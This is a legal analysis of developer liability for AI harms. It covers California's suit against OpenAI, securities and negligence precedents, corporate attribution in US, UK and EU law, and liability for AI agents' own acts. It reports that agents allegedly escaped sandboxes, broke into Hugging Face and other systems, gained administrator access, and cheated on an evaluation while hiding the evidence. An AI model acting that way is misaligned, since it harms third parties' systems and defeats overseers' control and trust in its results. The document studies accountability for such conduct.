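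The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured users and the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure sandboxes. According to the complaint, OpenAI in fact "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and continued experiments despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models. In the weeks before the attack, it allegedly ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped and were misusing other people's computing resources. On this theory, the company's internal breaches helped make its public assurances misleading.

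The complaint alleges a wider pattern in which agents attacked databases of widely used code and foreign government databases holding health information, and gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. The company told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK points out that these are cases the company itself reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The state also accuses OpenAI of withholding subpoenaed information.

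The suit makes two claims. The first, under the Unfair Competition Law, is over the misleading statements and the agents' unauthorised access to other people's systems. The second is for public nuisance, a wrong that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people, under provisions of California's Civil Code that date from 1872. This claim does not require a misleading statement. The state argues that unsafe testing endangers anyone who depends on a computer connected to the internet, and that this danger outweighs the social value of such testing.

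The nuisance claim is the bolder of the two. Its best precedent is probably a 2017 California appeal court decision against companies that had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing it was dangerous. That precedent helps explain why the complaint accuses OpenAI of "knowingly" developing models without adequate safeguards. OpenAI can reply that it was running a private test, whereas the paint companies were marketing a product. Courts elsewhere have been wary of extending nuisance law. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court overturned a $465 million nuisance judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers.

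SB 53 does not appear to be central to the suit. The complaint's caption cites only section 17200 and the nuisance provision, and its introduction does not mention SB 53. The state could still use SB 53 in its section 17200 claim, because a breach of any other law can count as an "unlawful" practice, but neither the Associated Press nor IBTimes UK reports that it has.

The state wants injunctions, an order to end the alleged nuisance, the return of money or property OpenAI acquired through unfair competition, and any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of the 80 or so losses of control as a violation, the two named defendants would together owe only about $400,000. Counting each misleading communication instead could produce a far larger total, as it did against Johnson & Johnson in the pelvic mesh case.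 Even so, an order governing how OpenAI runs its tests would probably matter more to the company than the penalties.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit seemed to single the company out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the company also listed the steps it had taken since July, including a detailed technical report, a separate independent report, notices to affected organisations and stronger safeguards across its research systems.

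OpenAI cannot defend against the deception claim by showing that other companies face the same problem, because a false assurance is still false even if competitors have also lost control of their agents. Other companies' problems are more relevant to the nuisance claim, where the court has to decide whether OpenAI behaved unreasonably. The repairs since July mainly affect what the court should order now.

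OpenAI has better arguments than the ones in its press statement. The state says in its complaint that the company has warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, which helps prove that it knew of the danger. But OpenAI can use the same warnings to argue that it did not mislead the public about how dangerous its models were. The state also objects that OpenAI "deliberately omits or removes" safeguards during experiments. Testers often have good reason to do this, since they can't tell whether a model could carry out a dangerous request if it refuses. But removing the safeguards makes the sandbox and the monitoring more important, and OpenAI allegedly reassured the public about both.

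The deception claim may therefore depend on comparing documents. The state needs specific assurances, with their dates, and records showing that they were untrue when OpenAI made them or left them uncorrected. The complaint's introduction describes the assurances only in general terms and does not name the internal policies. OpenAI's later comments may help either side. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes a statement in which OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and evidence of what capable agents can do "without proper safeguards". The state could read the second phrase as an admission that proper safeguards were missing, and OpenAI could say it was describing a danger that the whole industry had underestimated.

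Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety* reports that in a 22 November newsletter, Bonta repeated his accusation that OpenAI "disregarded red flags". As of early December 2026, there is no known ruling in the case or response from OpenAI in court.

### What investors can claim

Investors can sue when a false statement about safety affected the price they paid for a company's shares. The main federal rule, Rule 10b-5, applies to both private and listed companies. A claim under it must show that the company made a false or misleading statement of material fact, and that it knew the statement was false or was reckless about it. Investors must also show that they relied on the statement and lost money because of it, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) does not have to.

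*SEC v. SolarWinds* is the closest precedent for a published safety policy that staff did not follow. SolarWinds sold software for managing computer networks, and in December 2020 it disclosed that hackers had planted malicious code in one of its products. The company had posted a "Security Statement" on its website describing its protections, including strong passwords and limits on employees' access to systems. In October 2023 the SEC sued the company and its head of information security, Timothy Brown. It alleged that internal messages and presentations contradicted the statement, showing that many staff had administrator rights and that some passwords were as weak as "solarwinds123".

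In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the case. He regarded the company's general statements about security in press releases, blog posts and podcasts as puffery. He also rejected the SEC's claims about the company's warnings to investors, its disclosures after the attack and its internal controls. But he allowed the fraud claims over the Security Statement to go ahead, because the SEC had plausibly alleged that its claims about passwords and access were false. SolarWinds had argued that the statement was for customers, but the judge answered that investors could also read it on the public website.

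The case never reached trial. The parties told the court in July 2025 that they had settled in principle, but in November 2025 the SEC dropped the case permanently. It said the decision was discretionary and did not necessarily reflect its view of other cases. One trial judge's ruling remains, based on allegations that the SEC never had to prove. The ruling does not bind other judges, but its reasoning would easily apply to a policy that describes how a developer secures its model weights.

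Investors fared worse in *Singh v. Cigna*, which a federal appeals court decided in 2019. Cigna, a health insurer, had told shareholders that it had "established policies and procedures" to comply with the rules of Medicare, the federal health programme. Its code of ethics stressed acting lawfully and with integrity. Regulators later found serious failures in Cigna's Medicare business and stopped it from enrolling new members. The share price fell. The court rejected the investors' claim because it found the statements "tentative and generic", and held that no reasonable investor would have taken them as an assurance that Cigna was complying.

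The two cases differ mostly in how detailed the companies' statements were. SolarWinds described particular controls, each of which the SEC could compare with the company's internal records. Cigna said only that it had procedures, which was true. AI safety policies contain both kinds of statement, often on the same page, so an investor's lawyer would look for those that specify what the developer does, when, and who must approve it.

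Safety claims can cost a company a lot of money when investors can point to specific statements. After an explosion killed 29 people at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch coal mine in 2010, shareholders sued over what the company had told them about its safety record. A federal judge let the case proceed, and it settled for $265 million.

### Internal rules as evidence of negligence

To prove negligence, a claimant must show that the developer owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused a kind of harm that the law compensates. The claim does not require a public statement. Claimants can plead negligence alongside deception, as Florida did when it sued OpenAI over ChatGPT in June 2026. The state's ten-count complaint includes four counts of deceptive and unfair trade practices and two of negligence, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state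 to sue OpenAI*.

Reasonable care means what a sensible developer would have done in the circumstances, and the jury decides what that was. The defendant's own rules are useful evidence because a company that writes down a precaution shows that it saw the danger and thought the precaution feasible. The California Supreme Court used similar reasoning in *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), a case about a collision with a police car on an emergency call. It held that a jury could consider the police department's own safety rules when deciding whether the officer had driven carefully, but could still find that an officer who broke them had taken reasonable care.

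Other states are more cautious. In *Wal-Mart v. Wright* (2002), a woman had slipped on a puddle at a store in Indiana and won $420,000. The trial judge had told the jury that Wal-Mart's manuals tended to show the degree of care the company recognised as ordinary. Indiana's Supreme Court ordered a new trial. It held that the instruction let jurors replace the legal standard with the company's own opinion of what was careful, though a company may ask more of its staff than the law does. The court did not object to the jury seeing the manuals.

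New York's highest court went further in *Gilson v. Metropolitan Opera* (2005), holding that breaking an internal rule is not negligence in itself and that a rule demanding more than reasonable care cannot be the basis for liability. Since a 1915 railway case, Virginia's courts have generally kept internal rules from juries.

This caution reflects a worry about punishing ambitious policies. Suppose one developer promises two rounds of safety testing and a competitor promises one. Each carries out a single round, and each model then causes the same harm. If a developer's own policy set the legal standard, only the first developer would be liable, although both had acted identically. SB 53 already gives developers an incentive to promise less, and this would strengthen it.

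The argument is a convincing reason not to make the policy the legal standard, but a weaker reason to hide the policy from the jury, which would then lose the best evidence of what the developer knew. Critics of the middle position in *Wright* can fairly say that jurors who learn that a company broke its own safety rule may pay little attention to an instruction about what the rule proves. It is hard to say how often this happens, but a developer can reduce the risk by explaining in the policy why its rules go beyond what the developer considers necessary, so that its lawyers can show the jury that explanation.

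A developer that promises little can still be found negligent. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for cargo lost in a storm because the tugs lacked working radios, even though most of the industry had not yet adopted them. Courts can therefore find that a whole industry has been careless. They can also use other companies' rules as evidence of what is practicable. Nine of the twelve policies that METR examined include a commitment to hold back a release if safeguards are not ready. A developer without such a commitment would have to explain why it thought the precaution unnecessary.

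OpenAI argues that every major lab faces the same challenge. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that evaluators such as METR have told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test, or on prompts to restrain them. If that is the industry's custom, it is some evidence that OpenAI's monitoring was reasonable, but a court could still find the custom too lax.

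Publishing a safety policy can strengthen a negligence claim in another way. In most states, someone who undertakes to protect other people can owe them a duty to do it carefully, particularly if those people rely on the undertaking. A hospital that skipped its own security tests because a developer had promised to run them might have such a claim. A stranger who had never read the policy would find it much harder to make one.

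Improving a policy after an accident carries less legal risk for developers. Federal and California rules of evidence generally prevent claimants from using later precautions to prove earlier negligence, because companies might otherwise leave a known danger unrepaired until the trial ended.

### The invented case under all three laws

The developer's transparency report falsely described the cyber evaluation as complete. Neither the FTC nor the Attorney General would need to show that anyone meant to deceive, so the team lead's secrecy in version A is no defence. They would still have to show that the claim was material, but customers deciding whether to connect the model to their own systems would probably have cared about it. The developer might argue that an isolated lie by an employee does not show a lack of reasonable measures, which is what the FTC alleged against Eli Lilly. But that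 argument applies to a charge about an implied promise, and the report contained an express statement of fact.

Version C has the same false statement, but it could mislead people for a much shorter time. The firm's prompt report would also help persuade a court to set a low penalty.

The maximum penalty under California's Unfair Competition Law depends almost entirely on how the court counts violations. The report could cost the developer $2,500 if counted once. If the developer had sent it to 10,000 business customers and the court counted each copy, the maximum would be $25 million, which is more than the losses the model caused. The submission to the federal customer could also lead to a claim under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its loss when a company knowingly or recklessly makes a false statement to get paid.

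Investors have a claim only if the developer sold securities, or others traded them, while the false statement remained uncorrected. They would have little trouble with the statement itself, which is closer to SolarWinds' specific claims than to Cigna's general ones. In version A, they would struggle to prove the required state of mind, because the people who wrote the report believed it. In version B, a vice-president knew, so the investors would argue that the company did too. The amounts could be large. If the developer were worth $40 billion and the news cut its value by 1%, the fall would be $400 million, or twenty times the losses from the model, though only people who bought at the inflated price could claim a share.

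The customers who lost the $20 million would base their claims on negligence or on their contracts. In California, they could show the jury the developer's promise to finish the evaluation first and the false record. The developer would find it awkward to argue that its rule demanded more than reasonable care, because its transparency report had presented the finished evaluation as a reason to trust the model.

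Two obstacles remain, and either could defeat the claim. One is that California law often denies compensation for purely financial losses to people who had no dealings with the defendant. The California Supreme Court applied that rule in 2019 to businesses that lost trade because of a huge gas leak near Los Angeles. If most of the $20 million is trade lost by people who had no dealings with the developer, they may recover nothing, however careless the release was.

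The customers must also prove that finishing the evaluation would have made a difference. If the model would have passed and gone on sale the same day, the skipped test did not cause their losses. In many negligence cases, nobody can find out what a missed inspection would have revealed. Here the developer probably still has the model, so an expert could complete the evaluation now, using the methods the team had at the time, and see whether it finds the weakness behind the losses.

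## Decide whether the employee's act counts as the firm's

A company can act only through people, so to hold it responsible for an employee's wrong, a court needs a rule for treating the employee's act or state of mind as the company's own. Lawyers call this attribution. Some duties do not require it, including, on the strict reading, SB 53's duty to comply with the framework. Attribution matters when liability depends on what somebody did or knew, as it does for fraud, false statements to the government and most serious crimes.

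Legal systems differ on whose acts count as the firm's. In US federal law, a junior employee's crime is often enough to convict the company, whereas UK prosecutors usually need to show that someone senior was responsible.

### Crimes by employees in US federal law

In *New York Central and Hudson River Railroad Company v. United States* (1909), the US Supreme Court held that a corporation can be convicted of a crime under federal law, though English lawyers had once thought a corporation could not commit one. The railroad's traffic managers had agreed to carry sugar from New York to Detroit for 18 cents per 100 pounds. The shippers paid the published rate of 23 cents and then claimed back the difference. The federal Elkins Act banned such rebates and made a railroad answerable for what its employees did within the scope of their employment. The trial court fined the assistant traffic manager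 $6,000 and the company $108,000.

The railroad argued that the fine punished innocent shareholders for something neither they nor the board had authorised. The Court answered that companies already paid damages for their agents' wrongs, and that criminal liability went "only a step farther". The managers had authority to set rates, and the railroad profited from the way they used it. The Court also observed that the government had not been able to enforce the ban on rebates while it could punish only individuals.

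Later courts applied the rule to statutes that don't mention employees. They settled on a two-part test, which the US Department of Justice (2003) set out in a memo to prosecutors. The employee must have acted within the scope of their duties and intended, at least in part, to benefit the company.

The second part, that the employee meant to benefit the firm, is easier to satisfy than it sounds. In 1985 a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of Automated Medical Laboratories, a blood-plasma company, after staff at a subsidiary falsified records to hide breaches from the Food and Drug Administration. The company argued that the employee behind the scheme was serving his own ambition, but the court replied that his career depended on the company doing well and staying out of trouble with the regulator. A team lead who falsifies a test record to meet a launch date is in a similar position.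 The requirement does exclude employees who work against their employer. In 1962 another appeals court overturned convictions of Standard Oil of Texas because the employees who had falsified its oil records were acting for somebody else's benefit.

Many states make it harder than the federal courts do to convict a company for an employee's crime. Under the Model Penal Code, a 1962 draft that many legislatures have borrowed from, a company is guilty of most ordinary crimes only if its board or a "high managerial agent" authorised or recklessly tolerated them.

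### Why a policy against the act does not protect the company

A developer's first defence will often be that the employee broke its rules. Federal courts have mostly rejected this defence. The leading case is *United States v. Hilton Hotels Corporation* (1972), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Hotels in Portland, Oregon, had illegally agreed to favour suppliers who contributed to a fund for attracting conventions, and to buy less from those who did not. The manager of one hotel and his assistant testified that they had twice told their purchasing agent to stay out of the boycott. The agent admitted threatening a supplier anyway, because he was angry with its representative.

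The court upheld the conviction of Western International Hotels, the company that ran the hotel. The purchasing agent's job was to choose suppliers, and he had used that authority to carry out the boycott. The judges thought companies pressed employees so hard to make money that general instructions to obey the law were easily ignored. A company therefore could not clear itself by giving instructions "without undertaking to enforce those instructions by means commensurate with the obvious risks".

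That wording seemed to let a company avoid liability if it enforced its rules properly. *United States v. Basic Construction* (1983) largely ruled that out, at least in the Fourth Circuit, which covers Virginia and neighbouring states. Two fairly junior employees of a road-paving company had rigged bids for state contracts. The company presented evidence that its senior officers knew nothing about the bid-rigging and that it had a long-standing, strictly enforced policy against it. The court still upheld the company's conviction because the employees had acted within their authority and for the company's benefit.

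Both were antitrust cases, and in *Hilton* the court said that judges attribute acts more readily when the crime requires no specific intent. The Second Circuit's *USA v. Ionia Management* (2009) shows that the rule also covers crimes of deliberate deception. Ionia managed an oil tanker whose crew used what they called a "magic hose" to pump oily waste into the sea, bypassing the equipment that should have cleaned it. The crew falsified the ship's oil record book, hid the hose from the Coast Guard and lied to its inspectors. A jury convicted Ionia on all eighteen counts, and the trial judge fined it $4.9 million. On appeal, a group of business and legal associations asked the court to make prosecutors prove that a company lacked effective policies for preventing crime. The court refused, saying that a compliance programme may help to show whether an employee acted within the scope of employment,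 but that prosecutors do not have to prove the programme was inadequate.

A policy can still define someone's job. If a developer allows only its security team to export model weights, a researcher who exports some has arguably acted outside their job. A rule about how to carry out an assigned task doesn't have that effect. The hypothetical team lead was responsible for recording evaluations and recorded one falsely, so breaking the developer's record-keeping rules would not take the act outside the scope of employment.

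These rulings have never satisfied everyone. In the years after *New York Central*, the court in *John Gund Brewing Co* held that a jury should decide whether an employer had given its instructions in good faith or had deliberately overlooked an employee's repeated violations of them. Hasnas (2010), in *The Discordance of New York Central Jazz*, called the 1909 decision a serious mistake and argued that punishing a company for its employees' crimes conflicts with the ethical basis of criminal law. This objection is strongest in a case like *Basic Construction*, where it is hard to say what more the company should have done. The practical counterargument is that a jury would struggle to tell whether a policy was sincere or merely convenient, and that the company keeps the profits either way.

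### When no single employee knew the whole story

At large developers, the people who run a test seldom write the public report about it. Suppose a tester knows that an evaluation stopped halfway but has never seen the report, while the report's author writes "complete" because the database shows a finished run. Both are honest, even though what they know between them is enough to show that the statement is false.

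*United States v. Bank of New England* (1987) is the main authority for combining what different employees know and treating it as the company's knowledge. Banks had to report cash withdrawals of more than $10,000. On 31 occasions a customer withdrew more than that in one visit by using several cheques, each for less than $10,000, and the bank filed no reports. The trial judge told the jury that if one employee knew one part of the reporting rule and other employees knew the rest, the bank knew all of it. The appeals court approved this instruction, reasoning that companies divide knowledge among their staff and should not escape liability because no department knew what the others were doing. The bank paid a fine of $1.24 million.

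Critics say that lawyers have read too much into the case. Thomas Hagemann and Joseph Grinstein argued in a 1997 law review article that the evidence pointed to employees who knew enough, or who had deliberately avoided finding out, so the court did not need to combine what different employees knew. A company can sensibly be said to know two facts held in different departments, but combining those facts does not create an intent to deceive. In the example about the unfinished test, no employee had that intent.

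The federal appeals court in Washington accepted that second point in 2010, in a case against Science Applications International, a government contractor that had told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission it had no conflicts of interest. The court set aside a verdict under the False Claims Act because the trial judge had let the jury combine pieces of innocent knowledge held by different employees. The Act still covers a company that deliberately or recklessly avoids the truth. A developer whose release team never opens the test logs could lose on that ground, even if the court doesn't combine what its employees knew.

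In version A of the invented case, the team lead knew that the record was false. If the lead also expected it to go to the federal customer, one person had all the knowledge that a charge of making a false statement requires. But if the lead thought the record was an internal formality, and the people who sent it out believed it, a prosecutor would have to combine one employee's lie with another's honest submission, which is much closer to what the court rejected in 2010.

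Whether a company is treated as knowing what its employees know also affects SB 53's good-faith exception. Under ordinary agency law, a company is treated as knowing what its employees know about matters within their own jobs, unless the employee is acting entirely against the company's interests. Under that rule, the team lead's knowledge would defeat the company's claim of good faith in version A. The company would answer that the exception depends on whether a statement was "reasonable under the circumstances", which should be judged from the position of the people who made it. No court is known to have decided this question.

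### When employers pay for employees' wrongs in civil law

An injured customer doesn't need to show a crime. Under respondeat superior, an employer is liable for wrongs its employees commit within the scope of employment, even if the employer itself was not careless. Many American courts follow the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of the law that the American Law Institute published in 2006. It says employees act within that scope when they perform assigned work or engage in conduct the employer controls. They act outside it when they follow an independent course of conduct that they do not intend to serve any purpose of the employer.

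An employee who falsifies an evaluation record to keep a launch on schedule is plainly acting within the scope of employment, because recording the evaluation was assigned work even if the employee did it dishonestly.

California's courts go further and ask whether the harm arose from a risk that is typical of the employer's business, or at least not so startling that it would be unfair to include the loss among the business's costs. The employee need not have been trying to help the employer. In *Carr v. Wm. C. Crowell Co.* (1946), a worker on a building site threw a hammer at a man from another firm during a quarrel about the job. The state's Supreme Court held his employer liable because quarrels are a normal risk of putting people to work together. But in *Lisa M. v. Henry Mayo Newhall Memorial Hospital* (1995), the same court held that a hospital was not vicariously liable for a technician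 who sexually assaulted a patient during an ultrasound examination, because the assault did not arise from his work, even though his job had given him the opportunity.

Employers can also be liable because of how an employee's position looks to outsiders. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the US Supreme Court applied this idea, known as apparent authority, to a society that writes safety codes for boilers. Volunteers on one of its committees had used its official correspondence to make a competitor's safety device look dangerous. The Court held the society liable for the antitrust violation, even though the volunteers weren't trying to help it, so that it would have a reason to stop such conduct. The same approach could help a customer who bought a model because a salesperson lied about its test results, even if the salesperson only wanted the commission.

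A plaintiff can sometimes sue the company for its own carelessness instead of relying on vicarious liability. One such claim is negligent supervision, which in California usually requires proof that the employer knew or should have known that a particular employee posed a particular risk. That would be hard to prove in version A if the team lead had a clean record. It would be easier to claim that the release process was careless, since the company let the launch depend on one person's database entry and had nobody compare it with the test logs.

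*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives an example of direct negligence. Researchers testing a model ask it to write a computer worm, which escapes through a weakness in the company's containment and spreads to millions of machines. The company may be liable for its poor precautions, and the injured parties would not have to show that any particular researcher did something wrong.

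The employee's rank matters most for punitive damages, which courts award to punish a defendant and can exceed the victim's losses. In California, a company pays them for an employee's conduct only if an officer, director or "managing agent" authorised or approved it, was personally guilty of malice, fraud or oppression, or knowingly kept on a dangerous employee. A managing agent is someone with real discretion over company policy, which the team lead almost certainly lacks but the vice-president in version B probably has. The vice-president could therefore expose the company to punitive damages by letting a false record go to customers.

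### The insider who steals model weights

An employee who takes a shortcut is still trying to get the employer's product out. A different rule may apply to an employee who sets out to hurt the company. The best-known example is the UK Supreme Court's decision in *WM Morrison Supermarkets v Various Claimants* (2020). Andrew Skelton, an internal auditor at the supermarket chain Morrisons, resented a disciplinary warning. In late 2013, the company gave him payroll data to pass on to its outside auditors. He did so but kept a copy, then posted the personal details of almost 100,000 employees online. On the day of the company's financial results, he sent copies to three newspapers. He was sentenced to eight years in prison.

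More than 9,000 current and former employees sued Morrisons. Two lower courts held the company vicariously liable because it had entrusted Skelton with the data and everything that followed was one connected chain of events. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. The test in English law is whether the wrong was so closely connected with what the employee had authority to do that it can fairly count as part of the job. Skelton's task was to send the data to the auditors. Publishing it was not part of that task, and he did it to pursue a vendetta against Morrisons. The court accepted that his job had given him the chance to publish the data, but held that this was not enough to make the company liable.

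Suppose an engineer with a similar grudge copies a model's weights and posts them online, and a stranger uses the model to attack a hospital. Under *Morrisons*, the hospital probably could not make the developer pay just because the thief was its employee. An American prosecutor would also struggle to convict the developer, because the engineer did not intend to benefit it.

The outcome in California is harder to predict. The hospital's lawyers would argue that insider theft is hardly startling, since developers name it as a danger in their own policies. They could add that a grudge against an employer arises from the job, as the quarrel did in the hammer case. The developer would rely on *Lisa M.* to reply that a theft can be foreseeable without being a typical part of the business. The developer probably has the better argument, but a court that wanted to compensate the hospital could find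 support for that decision.

In all these places the stronger claim would be that the developer was careless with the weights. Its success depends on whether better precautions would have prevented the theft. The trial judge in *Morrisons* found one failing in the company's own security, the lack of an organised system for deleting such data after use. He also found that a better system would not have stopped Skelton, so the claim failed. A developer that let one engineer copy the weights without a colleague's approval would be in a worse position, since requiring that approval might well have prevented the theft.

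The question is also harder for workers supplied by a vendor, such as the data-labelling workers who got hold of a key to Anthropic's models in 2026. Employers are generally not vicariously liable for independent contractors. On the day it decided *Morrisons*, the UK Supreme Court also held that Barclays was not liable for sexual assaults by a self-employed doctor who had examined job applicants for the bank. American courts look mainly at who controls how the work is done, so a developer that directs a vendor's workers day to day may have to answer for them, whatever the contract calls them.

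### The UK's senior-manager rule

For decades, British prosecutors struggled to convict large companies of crimes that require a guilty mind. The leading case, *Tesco v Nattrass* (1971), began when a Tesco shop charged a customer the full price for washing powder that a poster offered at a discount. The store manager had failed to check the shelves. Tesco had a defence if the fault lay with "another person", and the House of Lords held that the manager was another person. Only people senior enough to be the company's "directing mind and will" counted as the company itself. This rule favoured the largest companies, because the people who run a chain with hundreds of shops are rarely involved in the daily work of each one, while the owner of a small firm may serve customers personally.

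Parliament has widened the rule twice. HSF Kramer's *Corporate criminal liability identification doctrine extended for all offences* explains that from 26 December 2023 a company also became liable for economic crimes, such as fraud, committed by its senior managers. The Crime and Policing Act 2026, which became law on 29 April 2026, extended this to every criminal offence. Its section 250 has been in force since 29 June, according to Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026). Dechert's *The UK Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) notes that the offences now include computer misuse and breaches of data-protection law. Both matter more to an AI developer than most of the economic crimes did. The section also covers some foreign companies.

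Under section 250, a company commits an offence if one of its senior managers commits it while acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority. Brightmine's *What is the impact of the Crime and Policing Act 2026* describes a senior manager as anyone who plays a significant role in deciding how the organisation's activities are run, or in running them. Job titles do not decide who qualifies. Chambers' *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* predicts that early cases will depend on whether the person's role covered a "substantial part" of the organisation's activities. An AI developer's head of model evaluations would be a good test, because they may manage only 30 of its 3,000 staff but must approve every frontier model before it goes on sale.

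A company is liable for a manager's crime if the manager was doing the type of thing that someone in that position would ordinarily do, according to an article on Mondaq. Prosecutors do not have to show that the company authorised the crime or knew about it. Hargreaves (2026), in *Section 250*, stresses that good compliance procedures are no defence. Osborne Clarke notes that a company can be guilty even when it is the victim. A head of infrastructure who misused access to the weights might in theory make the developer guilty of a crime against itself. The developer's lawyers would say that stealing is not the type of thing the job involves, and a prosecutor seems unlikely to bring the case.

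The British and American rules now look alike in several ways, but only the British rule depends on the employee's rank. The purchasing agent in *Hilton* made his employer criminally liable in Oregon. In Britain he would probably be too junior to do so, unless choosing suppliers counted as managing a substantial part of the business.

### The EU rule after Deutsche Wohnen

European Union law on regulatory fines is closer to the American approach. In 2019 Berlin's data-protection authority fined Deutsche Wohnen, a property company, more than €14 million for keeping tenants' personal data longer than necessary. A Berlin court stopped the case because German law required the authority to trace the breach to an identified person in the company's management.

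In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a company is liable under the General Data Protection Regulation for breaches by anyone acting in the course of its business and on its behalf. A data protection authority does not have to name the person or show that managers took part or knew, but it must show that the breach was intentional or negligent.

Article 101 of the AI Act also makes fines depend on intention or negligence, so the Commission has a good argument for applying the same approach to AI developers. No known ruling addresses the point. If the approach does apply, the Commission may have an easier task in version A, because it could rely on the team lead's own intention instead of having to prove that the company was negligent in trusting a single record.

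The Court of Justice has been equally strict about compensation. In 2024 a German legal publisher, juris, argued that it should not have to compensate a man who had received unwanted advertising, because an employee had ignored its instructions. The court held that a company cannot escape liability merely by showing that someone under its authority disobeyed. That rule may not apply to employees who use data for their own purposes, so the decision does not necessarily help the victims of someone like Skelton.

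### The invented case in each system

The table covers only whether the conduct counts as the developer's, assuming the developer released the model in all three places. A claimant would still have to prove the rest of the case.

| | Version A: the team lead acted alone | Version B: the vice-president knew |
|---|---|---|
| US federal crime | Yes, if the lead expected the record to go to the government | Yes, if either of them did |
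| US civil claim | Yes | Yes, with a risk of punitive damages |
| UK crime | Probably not | Yes, if the vice-president committed the offence |
| UK civil claim | Yes | Yes |
| EU fine | Probably | Yes |

The UK entry for version B is conditional because section 250 applies only if the senior manager commits the crime. A vice-president who signed the false submission, knowing it was false and hoping to win the contract, would probably be guilty of fraud, but one who only heard a rumour and said nothing might not be. Prosecutors would want emails showing what the vice-president knew and whether it was the vice-president's job to stop the release.

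In version A, a British prosecutor would more likely use the separate offence of failing to prevent fraud, which does not depend on the employee's rank. *Morrisons* would not help the developer with the civil claims, because the team lead was doing the assigned work, however badly, and had no grudge against the company. The answers are the same in version C, because finding and reporting the false record doesn't change who made it.

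### Acts by AI agents that no employee ordered

All these rules depend on an act by a human being. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were software, and nobody at OpenAI is known to have told them to do it. Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, argues that the attack would have been a series of crimes if a person had carried it out, but that no criminal offence clearly covers what happened. American law requires an employee with a guilty mind, and British law usually requires a senior manager with one. An AI system is not an employee or a legal person.

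The gap is limited to crimes that require intent, in cases where all the humans involved were careless or unlucky. If an engineer sees that agents have escaped and deliberately lets them continue, the engineer may have the guilty mind the crime requires. Civil negligence claims don't require anyone to have a guilty mind, as the example of the escaped worm shows, because the carelessness lies in the company's testing.

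Mihailis Diamantis, an American law professor, has proposed closing the gap by treating a company's AI systems much like its staff. As Slabe summarises the proposal, the law should stop assuming that companies act only through people. If a company controls an AI system and benefits from what it does, the system's conduct should count as the company's. Courts could infer a guilty state of mind from a pattern of harmful conduct. The proposal is attractive because judges already know how to apply respondeat superior, and because a company could not reduce its liability by using software for work it would otherwise have given to people.

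Slabe calls this "an elegant repair" but prefers a new offence, for three reasons. Under respondeat superior, the company's precautions don't matter, so a careful developer would be as guilty as a reckless one. A pattern of conduct may be hard and expensive to prove. And prosecutors would still have to fit the behaviour of software to a crime that legislators defined for people. Under Slabe's alternative, prosecutors would prove that a company's AI system caused serious harm, and the company could defend itself by proving that it had taken reasonable precautions.

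The first objection applies equally to the existing rule for human employees, as the Basic Construction case shows. Someone who accepts that rule needs a further reason to reject it for software. One possible reason is that a company can train and dismiss employees, and employees also fear prison themselves, so they are partly deterred even if the company does nothing. With AI agents, prevention depends entirely on the company. That seems to make the company's precautions more relevant to its guilt, which favours Slabe's approach.

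The analogy with staff is also hard to apply in detail. The agents in July were working on an evaluation that OpenAI had given them, which resembles the purchasing agent doing his job by forbidden means. But Slabe describes the attack as part of an effort to cheat on that evaluation and hide the evidence. An employee who cheats on the employer's own test is hardly trying to benefit the employer, so under the present rules the company might not be responsible for the act. A court would have to decide what it means for software to intend to benefit a company, or drop that requirement.

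It is also harder to decide which company is responsible when one builds a model and another uses it. For example, a bank's AI agent, running on a developer's model, might break into a competitor's systems. Both companies profit from the agent, and each controls part of its behaviour. The bank chose the task and the permissions, while the developer trained the model and can change it. Courts have faced a similar problem with workers lent by one firm to another, and they usually ask who controlled the particular task. That test would often point to the bank, even if the fault was in the training.

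Strict liability in civil law would avoid most of these questions, including whether the agent resembled an employee. Gabriel Weil, another law professor, has argued that building frontier AI should be in the same legal class as keeping wild animals, so that the developer pays for the harm however careful it was. Van der Merwe and colleagues think frontier development could conceivably qualify as an abnormally dangerous activity, but point out that courts are reluctant to add to the list of such activities. A judge is therefore more likely to ask whether the people who ran the agents took reasonable care, at least until a legislature changes the law.

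## Decide whether diligence excuses the firm

When a court treats an employee's act as the firm's, the firm will usually argue that it did everything it reasonably could to prevent the act. Depending on the law, that argument may be irrelevant, reduce the penalty or defeat the case.

### What a firm gains by proving diligence

| Law | Effect of proving diligence | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| EU competition law | None | The Commission gives no credit for a compliance programme |
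| US federal criminal law | Can lower the penalty or persuade prosecutors not to charge | No defence at trial |
| California's SB 53, on the strict reading | Can lower the penalty | No court is known to have ruled on this |
| Punitive damages for discrimination (*Kolstad*) | Blocks punitive damages but not ordinary compensation | The employer made good-faith efforts to obey the law |
| Punitive damages in California | No separate defence | The claimant must prove fault by an officer, director or managing agent |
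| Model Penal Code | Full defence to some offences | The company proves that the responsible senior manager was diligent |
| Australian federal criminal law | Full defence in some cases | The company proves diligence if the case rests on a senior manager's conduct |
| Italy's Decree 231 | Full defence | The company had an effective programme before the offence |
| US workplace-safety law | Full defence | The company proves four elements |
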